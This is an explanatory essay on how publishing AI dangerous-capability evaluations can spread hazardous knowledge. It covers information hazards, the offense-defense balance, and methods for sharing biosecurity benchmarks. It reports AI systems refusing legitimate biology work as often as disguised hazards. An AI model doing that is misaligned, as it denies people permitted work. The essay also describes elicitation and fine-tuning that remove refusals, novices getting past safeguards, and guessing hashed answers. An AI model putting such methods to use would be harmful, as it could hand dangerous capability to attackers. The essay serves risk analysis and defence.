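# The risk that publishing AI evaluations spreads dangerous knowledge

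## What did Shevlane and colleagues warn about?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help make a weapon. Companies that build large general-purpose models run these tests, as do some outside groups. The public usually learns the results from a model report (also called a system card or model card), where the developer describes the model and its safety tests. Publishing the results lets outsiders judge whether a model is safe to release, but it can also give useful information to people who want to cause such harm.

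In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and warned that publishing these evaluations could spread dangerous knowledge. Toby Shevlane, of Google DeepMind, had 20 co-authors from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper focused on very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability to build new AI systems.

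Models need to be tested for dangerous skills because they pick up skills during training that their developers may not foresee. A company could end up with a model that is good at weapons design without having wanted one. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted test results to influence expensive decisions. They argued that a bad enough result should make a developer delay or pause a training run. Results should also inform whether a model is released, with what guardrails, and how heavily the developer protects it against theft and misuse. Developers should tell other people what they find, too. Shevlane (2023) wrote in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, that this reporting would help others prepare for risks or reduce them. The same reporting could also spread dangerous knowledge.

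### True information that does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the general problem twelve years earlier. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, can be dangerous. A general idea can also be enough, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Even drawing attention to a possibility can cause harm, without any details and even when the facts are already public. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. He reasoned that a person who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must search for a good one, and public alarm about one of them shortens the search.

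There is at least one documented case of warnings about weapons drawing a terrorist group's attention to them. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quoted a 1999 message between two al-Qaeda leaders about a class of weapons the group was considering. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them," it read. According to the message, the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy the weapons were to make. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Pita and Gunaratna also reported that George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to another group's attack in Tokyo in 1995. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) gave an older example in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Japan started developing biological weapons after Western powers publicly renounced them in the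 Geneva protocols, because it concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful.

Bostrom wanted only to catalogue such harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Shevlane and colleagues never use his terms, but the first hazard they describe in section 5.2 of their paper closely fits his definition. The hazard is that evaluators will spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. They name four kinds of information that could have this effect: results, evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

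### Four kinds of hazardous information

Shevlane and colleagues worried that publishing evidence of a new AI capability could spur investment in new weapons, cyber-offence or digital tools for oppressing citizens. Suppose a test shows that a model can do some part of weapons work that nobody had seen a machine do before. Even if the published result contains no instructions, a government that had doubted whether AI was worth the money for this purpose now knows that it works and can fund its own programme. They compared this to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, whose most valuable secret, people have said, was that it was possible.

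For this they cited *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), in which the philosopher Toby Ord explained how one bare fact could matter so much. During the war, governments did not know even roughly what a bomb would cost, or whether it would take years or decades, and money spent on a failed attempt would be wasted. Ord compared their position to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government values a bomb at 10 and expects an attempt to cost 4. If it puts the chance of success at 30%, the attempt is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it holds back. If a rival then explodes a bomb, the government raises its estimate to nearly 100%. The attempt is now worth almost 10, so it goes ahead.

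The Soviet Union did enlarge its programme right after Hiroshima, but its spies had already supplied thousands of pages of technical documents, so we cannot tell from this case how much knowing that a bomb was possible mattered on its own. The argument also depends on surprise, because a test score that confirms what everyone already assumed would not change anyone's decisions. Shevlane and colleagues did limit their point to results that reveal *novel* offensive technologies.

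The risk from publishing a dataset comes from its content. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and one on a hazardous subject may pair expert questions with their correct answers. Someone could download those pairs and use them to fine-tune a model that is free to copy, which means training it further until it gives similar answers itself. Shevlane and colleagues gave this risk one sentence and did not estimate how much a model would gain. The gain presumably varies a lot, because a few hundred multiple-choice questions are little training material compared with thousands of worked solutions to practical problems.

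Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, because its ordinary answers can understate its abilities. The paper gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when they prompted it to reason in steps. But a method that works for a tester may also work for a bad actor who has a similar model. The tester might spend weeks finding the right prompts or building the right training set, and the bad actor could then copy the method from the write-up in an afternoon.

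Shevlane and colleagues urged particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or time-consuming experiments to produce. They did not explain why, but publishing such a technique would let others copy it without that skill or effort. Lewis and colleagues had made a similar argument about biology, that when a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release. By that logic, publishing a prompt that anyone would try in the first hour adds little risk.

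The last kind is trained models. Safety researchers sometimes make a model dangerous on purpose in order to study it. If it leaks, whoever gets hold of it can use the dangerous capability without learning a technique or doing any training. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished cases where a researcher applies an off-the-shelf method, such as fine-tuning an existing model, from cases where producing the capability is itself a research contribution that an academic conference would accept. They compared the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties to learn what it could become. They thought such work might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment before it starts.

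Virologists had a similar dispute over publication. Lewis and colleagues described how, around 2011, two laboratories studied whether a virus that did not pass reliably between people could become more contagious. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing the papers, and a moratorium on such research followed. Supporters said that health agencies needed the findings to watch for dangerous mutations in nature. Opponents said that the scientists were creating the risk they claimed to study. Officials eventually lifted most of the moratorium and added rules for vetting proposals before funding. The argument over publication was still largely unresolved as of 2018, even though virologists had decades of experience with dangerous materials. AI researchers had no comparable experience in 2023.

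### Openness and caution over the same material

Two sections earlier in the same paper, Shevlane and colleagues ask developers to share more. Section 3.3 recommends that they report worrying test results to other developers, third parties or regulators, and that they share risk assessments before release with auditors, regulators or the public, so that others can criticise them. It also recommends scientific reports that encourage further research, and educational demonstrations, such as videos, that show policymakers and the public what a model can do.

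This list overlaps almost item by item with the one in section 5.2. An incident report discloses a result, and a scientific report that others can build on has to explain how the testers got the model to perform, which is an elicitation technique. Demonstrations are perhaps the most awkward case, because a video vivid enough to convince a minister that a capability is real will also convince anyone else who sees it, which makes it an attention hazard almost by design.

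Shevlane and colleagues told researchers to "exercise caution" over results and elicitation techniques, but did not say when caution should outweigh openness or who should decide. Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, another co-author, had earlier proposed a framework for weighing publication, but the paper does not apply it. The nearest thing to a rule is a sketch of what rival developers might tell one another. Developers would promptly report serious alignment problems, meaning cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, but give only a high-level account of how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, they would say only that a model had passed some high threshold and withhold the rest until release. Shevlane and colleagues offered this sketch as an illustration, and it does not cover what the public should see.

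The tension remained two years later, when Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They observed that a company or country may well want to warn others when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. They offered no way of choosing between these two concerns.

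Keeping information secret can also be risky. Bostrom noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the secret is valuable. Ord gave two wartime examples. In 1940, Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists began disappearing from journals. In 1945, the US government released an official account of the project, then noticed that it included a sentence about a technical problem meant to stay secret, and removed it from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

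### Competition and contamination

Section 5.2 gives developers two more reasons to withhold results, neither of which involves weapons. One is competitive pressure. Results shared before release can alert a rival to a coming product, and the rival may then rush its own and spend less time on safety. Dangerous capabilities also tend to rise with general ability, so a competitor can learn from a weapons test score alone that it has fallen behind.

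A recent case shows how much information a company can withhold for this reason. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that tests AI models, access to internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is close to the one Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023, but any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and an outside reader can't tell which concern led to the redactions.

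The other reason is contamination, the leak of test questions or answers into a model's training data, which makes its score meaningless. This can happen by accident, when someone posts a dataset online and a developer later collects it with other web data for training. It can also be deliberate, and Shevlane and colleagues cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker built its cars to pass the test. Contamination can make a model seem either less or more dangerous than it is. Training on a test of safe behaviour may make it look safer, while training on a test of knowledge may make it look more capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises the second problem for biological benchmarks. To address contamination, Shevlane and colleagues proposed keeping some evaluations private.

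A model report may leave material out because it could help someone do harm, because it could help a rival, or because releasing it would spoil the test. These reasons justify withholding different amounts of information. The risk of spoiling a test is a reason to withhold the questions, but hardly ever the score. Competitive concerns should fade once the product is on sale, whereas a dangerous technique may stay dangerous for years. All three reasons could apply to a set of expert questions about weapons.

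Readers often cannot tell why a passage was withheld, and even a stated reason may be slightly off. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) compared the full text of an Anthropic risk report with the public version. Anthropic had made five redactions, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought the redactions broadly reasonable. But one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and METR would have labelled the public safety passage "public safety and operational security". Only someone who had read the hidden passages could have made these small corrections. More exact labels would carry a risk, because labelling a particular paragraph too dangerous to print also shows an adversary where to look.

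## When does publishing an evaluation help attackers more than defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for judging whether publishing research that people could misuse leads, on balance, to more misuse or less. They considered only security, so a finding that publication helps attackers would still have to be weighed against the ordinary benefits of open science.

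Publishing an evaluation does not help attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another anyway, or those who cannot understand and apply it. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a laboratory and years of training. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, since a description of how a detection system works may show them how to avoid it.

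Defenders may also already know about the danger, in which case warning them adds nothing. If they don't, the value of publishing depends on how many more people start working on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily it spreads. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but a fix that requires millions of people to change their habits may never be adopted.

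Attackers of middling ability gain the most from publication. Suppose a paper describes a technique that is hard to think of but fairly easy to follow. A well-funded state laboratory would have found it without help, and someone with no training couldn't use it even with the paper. A competent engineer who would never have had the idea gains a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe called this middle range of capability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. An original insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves, working code helps less skilled people, and a trained model is most useful to those who couldn't afford to train one.

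### Software flaws and the GPT-2 dispute

Computer security has the longest experience with this problem, and its researchers generally favour disclosure. They usually warn the software's maker first and publish after it has had time to prepare a patch, which they call responsible disclosure. Some published at once. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), supporters of immediate publication wanted to force defenders to act, while software makers preferred to coordinate.

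Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. An attacker may well have found the flaw already, too, since software flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

Publication can help defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The problem can be worse in biology, because nobody has managed to make vaccines for some viruses, and knowing more about how to produce one of those viruses doesn't help anyone protect against it. The *International AI Safety Report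 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which they have good reason to keep. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls and could raise false alarms.

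Both sides of the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a language model, borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI announced the model in February and held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Among the critics, a University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that secrecy was an ineffective defence. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI had delayed for several months, when a month or so was common for software flaws.

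Waiting a month before disclosing a software vulnerability makes sense because a patch takes about that long. People's trust in written text was not going to change that quickly, or even in six months. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same history, which is that giving an active research community access seems to make products more robust. It bases this on the experience of security researchers, who faced legal and reputational attacks before today's disclosure processes developed. The argument is persuasive for faults that an AI developer can repair, such as a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. It is less persuasive when the evaluation shows that a model anyone can download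 contains dangerous knowledge.

Even when a weakness can be fixed, publishing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that 1,162 citations in 16 review papers included 1.24 papers on attacking AI systems for every one on defending them. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15. These ratios don't measure how many attacks remain unanswered, because one attack paper can prompt several defences or none.

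### Results, datasets, techniques and models

The framework gives different answers for the four kinds of information that evaluations produce.

| What is published | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Little, unless the capability is a surprise. A score doesn't explain how to do anything. | A lot. Developers and governments can tighten safeguards, and few outsiders can run the tests themselves. | Usually favours defence |
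| Evaluation datasets | Training material, especially for people with weaker models. | Outsiders can check scores and test other models, until the questions leak into training data. | Depends on the subject: better for software flaws with patches than for weapons |
| Elicitation techniques | A lot, if the technique was hard to find and they have a similar model. | Other testers stop underestimating their models. Developers can block some techniques on models they host. | Often favours attack |
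| Trained models | The capability itself, with little skill or expense. | Little that supervised access would not also provide. | Favours attack |

These are judgements about typical cases. The row on datasets is the easiest to check, because several groups have trained AI agents on the kinds of tasks that cybersecurity evaluators use.

### Test tasks as training material

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had existing models attempt 658 "capture the flag" challenges from a public teaching archive. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The researchers used 486 successful attempts to train open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The largest model's average score on three separate benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. The researchers had removed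 three puzzles that also appeared in those benchmarks, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. They acknowledged that their approach lowered "the technical barrier to training powerful cybersecurity agents", but believed that open research with safeguards would strengthen defence.

Unlike those puzzles, which were written for people, the CyberGym benchmark was made for AI. It asks an agent to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used 260 of its tasks to train a small planning model that advises a larger model, then tested the pair on 200 other tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the larger model, the pair solved 84.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 77.0% without the trained planner when it could learn from its earlier failures on each task, so training on the benchmark added 7.5 percentage points.

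Keeping CyberGym private would not have prevented this sort of training. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made their own tasks from public records of software flaws, including the two collections that CyberGym's creators used. They trained an open-weight model on these tasks, raising its CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%, and released it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report on a new model, describes training on the same type of task. One public project supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws for such tasks. With so much raw material available, publishing another cybersecurity benchmark probably adds little. Publishing questions that biologists wrote from unpublished laboratory experience could add much more, because there may be no public substitute.

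All this is evidence of reuse, mostly by people who hope to improve defence. None of these papers documents a case in which someone used a published evaluation to do harm. Attackers do have plenty of published work to draw on. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) audited 54 papers presenting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks in tests, excluding benchmarks. It found that 57% acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, and 39% released their code.

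The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety. Attackers don't disclose which publications they used, and an investigator who recovers a malicious program can rarely tell what its author read or what data went into the model that helped write it. When disasters are very rare, a few years without one are almost no evidence of safety. If publication doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, three years without one would still be 94% likely, compared with 97% if nobody had published.

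### "Someone will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this argument should carry no weight. They wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories discover the same hazardous technique. Each expects the other four to publish, concludes that its own paper will make no difference, and publishes. The technique becomes public because every laboratory expected it to, whereas a shared rule against publishing would have kept it among the five.

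The obvious objection to the proposed rule is that a laboratory controls only its own decision. If the other four will publish regardless, a laboratory that holds back loses the credit and protects nobody. The rule is therefore most useful where few groups can do the work and they can agree on a policy, and less useful where thousands of people could reach the same result in a weekend. Even then, a delay may give defenders time to prepare. The framework still counts what attackers could discover for themselves, and excludes only the argument that other researchers will tell them.

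Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the related argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. That seems too strict, because a field can choose a rule for its future papers but can't withdraw what is already public.

### What public models already supply

A newer version of the argument is that if anyone can use a capable model, or download one only a few months behind it, testing that model seems to reveal nothing that a curious person couldn't find out by asking it.

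OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do after the release. On most tests, these versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its own "High" risk threshold. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. In cybersecurity, training on 264 public challenges produced only a slight gain, within the margin of error. The researchers attributed the small gain to the extensive general training the model had already received, which may explain why the weaker models in the study by Zhuo and colleagues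 gained more from similar puzzles.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI published its scores and a general account of its method, but withheld the altered models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this account might help an adversary, but judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk because they had shared only high-level details.

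They also recommended considering absolute risk, as well as comparing each model to those already available, because a series of releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. This is the same problem as with the five laboratories, but spread out over time.

The argument from public models also assumes that anyone who has a model can use all of its capabilities. In the *Mastermind* experiments, GPT-5.5 solved 23.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 84.5% with the trained planner and up to eight attempts. Du and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 23.5% with no plan, 32.0% with the benchmark's own solution, and 39.5% with a good written plan. The plan helped the smaller model more than the solution did, which supports treating elicitation techniques as more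 sensitive than datasets.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) presents a system that divides hacking tasks among several AI agents working in parallel. Using the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it solved 97.5% of Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles. Fifteen months earlier, the best model in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison had solved 30%. Some of that improvement came from newer models, but the experiments showed that every component of the system contributed. Someone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 and could follow the paper, but could not have designed the system, would be in the Goldilocks zone.

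The existence of capable public models is a good reason to publish what an ordinary user would discover in an afternoon, but a poor reason to publish a technique that took experts months to develop. It doesn't apply to a model that its developer has tested but not released, because outsiders can't use it yet.

### A study that was itself an attention hazard

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to make such a decision about their own results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The paper reports an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and worked on problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with several leading models and working with only the internet.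 The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each did longer computing tasks in just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers reported that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

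Every task in the study took place on a computer, so success may not carry over to a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses the study alongside a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their paper was an attention hazard, because people without training can learn from it that AI can supply some of the expertise they lack. They published it because withholding the finding would hide a fast-changing risk from those who need to respond to it and delay better access controls and other safeguards. They reported aggregate results and left out operational detail.

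The framework mostly supports publishing. Someone who wants to cause harm learns that a chatbot is worth trying, which is easy to guess. The companies that run the chatbots learn that their safeguards barely slowed anyone down, and each can change its own system for all its users at once. The case for publishing is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

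## How can a biosecurity test be shared without spreading what it tests?

A test is usually most useful when its questions and answer key are public, because any laboratory can then run it, compare its model with others and point out mistakes in it. But a public test on biological weapons, with its answer key, would also be a guide to them.

Virologists faced the same problem in a dispute over two papers on making H5 influenza more contagious. The US advisory board wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, but officials found no workable way to get those details to the scientists who needed them. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012.

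People who build biosecurity tests have tried several compromises between full publication and secrecy: asking about less dangerous knowledge, restricting who receives the questions, scrambling the answers, and waiting for a fix before publishing.

### Asking about nearby knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Earlier tests were mostly private, which made it hard for outside researchers to work on reducing the danger.

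WMDP consists of proxy questions, which test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge so that the hazardous knowledge itself need not be published. Some questions cover precursors, such as existing research that someone would need to understand before attempting something more dangerous. Others cover neighbouring material. For example, where a chemistry topic ranges from harmless to very sensitive, WMDP asks about material near the boundary. The remaining questions cover components, such as one working part of a cyberweapon, without explaining how to assemble all the parts.

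Before release, experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped the team review the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict the spread of military and dual-use technology. The team also left out some subjects altogether.

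The WMDP benchmark shrank in its first year, from 4,157 questions in the Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, to 3,668 in the conference version. The reason isn't clear. Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions while building the dataset, but even if they removed all of those between the two versions, that would explain only a quarter of the 489 missing questions.

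The public questions are a useful proxy only if they track the dangerous knowledge they stand for. To check this, Li and colleagues tested two models on the public biology questions and the 122 withheld ones. Each model scored about the same on both sets, and the scores stayed close after the researchers applied "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. This is encouraging, but two models are a small sample, and both were much weaker than today's.

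A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about precursors and components probably can't help with a weapon that depends on them, but a model that answers correctly may still be unable to combine those facts into a working sequence of steps.

This reasoning assumes that nobody trained the model to fail the test. An early version of the unlearning method reduced one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would get 25%. It also removed much of the introductory virology a student might ask about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a lower score does not show that the hazardous capability is completely or permanently gone. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge with an automated attack and by examining the model's internal states. Both attempts failed, but the attack used only one question from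 each of two subjects.

The best models also stopped getting low scores on WMDP some time ago. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. The benchmark was most useful for the reassurance a low score gave, which it can no longer provide for models at this level, and a high score doesn't show whether a model could help with practical work.

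Proxy questions keep the most dangerous facts out of a test, but the rest of the test is still exposed, including the answer key. Li and colleagues accepted this because they judged the areas they covered unlikely to add significant risk, and much of the material was already easy to find online.

Access is more restricted for a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation that helped build WMDP, asks applicants for their institutions and collaborators and makes them agree not to pass the collection on. The papers came from a public database, so anyone could find a given one. The restriction protects the selection, because an expert's list of which papers matter would save a newcomer a lot of searching.

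### Restricting who gets the questions

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that virologists face in the lab. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Many questions show an image and ask what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions in the 2025 version.

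Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The web-search filter makes the test a better measure of expertise but riskier to publish. SecureBio kept the questions whose answers were hard to find online, so publishing the answer key would make those answers easy to find. It left out a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous. Scientists use the remaining techniques every day for beneficial research, but advice on fixing a failed experiment could also help someone doing harmful work.

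SecureBio therefore describes the test publicly but controls who gets the questions. A developer can give SecureBio access to its model, as OpenAI did for a week in April 2026 with unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. One of these versions scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. A developer can also run the questions itself. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on a version of the test dated 24 July 2026. That version has 279 questions, of which Reflection used the 107 that need no image. Experts scored 21.1% on these and the best model scored 56.4%. These figures don't show whether models improved between April and July, because the questions were different.

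Restricting access to a test protects both its questions and its answers, and makes contamination less likely. But it depends on every recipient keeping the material safe, and each developer that runs the test is another place it could leak from. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three more non-public biology tests, and Reflection used all three as well.

Restricting access to a benchmark also limits who can find mistakes in it. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Either the models shared an error or the experts were wrong, and the second explanation becomes more plausible the more models outperform experts. Any virologist could review the disputed questions if the benchmark were public, but because it is restricted, SecureBio has to find people it trusts and ask them.

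Publishing a few sample questions helps outsiders understand a test a little, and a larger sample reveals more. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that benchmarks are the only biological-risk evaluations in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, partly because sample questions are usually available. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems refuse dangerous biology requests without also refusing legitimate ones. Its 107 evaluations comprise 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional requests that conceal a hazard. One evaluation of each type is public, and access to the full set is restricted.

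There is a clear case for withholding the 46 concealed hazards, because together they would give people a collection of disguised requests to try on real systems. But the main finding, a surprising one, was that many systems refused legitimate work at least as often as the concealed hazards. A sceptical reader would want to know whether the "routine" tasks were really harmless, and can check only one of them. Since those tasks came from published research, Wintermute and colleagues might have been able to release more of them at little risk, although developers could then have trained their models to accept those particular requests.

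Reflection AI took a different precaution in a small uplift study, which compared its own model with a competitor's. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory task on paper. An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 things that a successful plan should contain. The people who wrote the list deliberately left out several key items so that it could not serve as instructions.

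As with WMDP, incomplete criteria make a low score more informative than a high one. A plan could meet all 14 criteria and still lack an essential step, but a plan that meets none of them would also fail against the complete list. In this study, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so the missing criteria probably made little difference. They would matter much more in a study where many participants did well.

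### Scrambling the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test without its answers so that anyone can still run it. The method is based on how websites store passwords. A well-designed site stores a hash instead of your password. The hash is the string of characters produced by putting the password through a mathematical function that is practically impossible to reverse. When you log in, the site hashes what you typed and checks whether the two strings match.

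For a test, the procedure works like this:

1. Each expert writes questions with short, exact answers and hashes every answer. Before hashing, the expert combines the answer with the text of its question, which serves as a "salt". The same answer then produces a different hash for each question, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashes and use it on the whole test.
2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, then sends each expert the questions that the others wrote. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way and send back the hashes.
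3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes don't match. This checks that the experts agree without the auditor ever seeing an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the questions in plain text along with the hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its replies and counts the matches.

An attacker can still guess an answer, hash it and see whether it matches, so the protection depends on how many answers are plausible and how long each guess takes. Bricman suggested making the hash function slow, at around one guess per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. The longest possible search, in minutes, is then the number of candidate answers divided by the number of cores.

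| Type of answer | Candidates | Longest search on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| One of four options, as in WMDP | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Any combination of ten statements, as in some virology test questions | 1,024 | About 17 hours |
| One entry in a list of a million | 1,000,000 | About 694 days |
| The same list, when a model ranks the right entry in its top 100 | 100 | 100 minutes |

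An attacker with 1,000 cores could test all million candidates in under 17 hours. The last row shows a bigger problem. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still rank the right answer among its 100 best guesses, and an attacker can then use the published hash to confirm which guess is right. Bricman acknowledged that only the slow function and the salt protect against this attack. He also argued that a model able to narrow a million possibilities to 100 already has some of the knowledge. That is true, but a person who wants to use the answer still gains a lot by learning which of the 100 is right. The protection therefore weakens as models improve, even if nobody finds a flaw in the cryptography.

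Hashing also limits which questions a test can include. Changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so each question needs a single answer with a single correct spelling. This works for the standard name of a chemical, but not for an explanation of why an experiment failed. Multiple-choice questions avoid the spelling problem, but they have so few options that an attacker can hash each one to find the correct answer.

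The questions also stay readable, so they show what experts consider worth hiding. This is an attention hazard, and Bricman worried that visibly concealing the answers would make people more eager to find them. One remedy he considered was to mix the sensitive questions with many unimportant ones, but this makes scores harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% overall while getting every important one wrong.

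None of the biology benchmarks described above uses hashed answers. WMDP publishes its answer key, and the other two restrict access to both their questions and answers.

### Publishing after a fix

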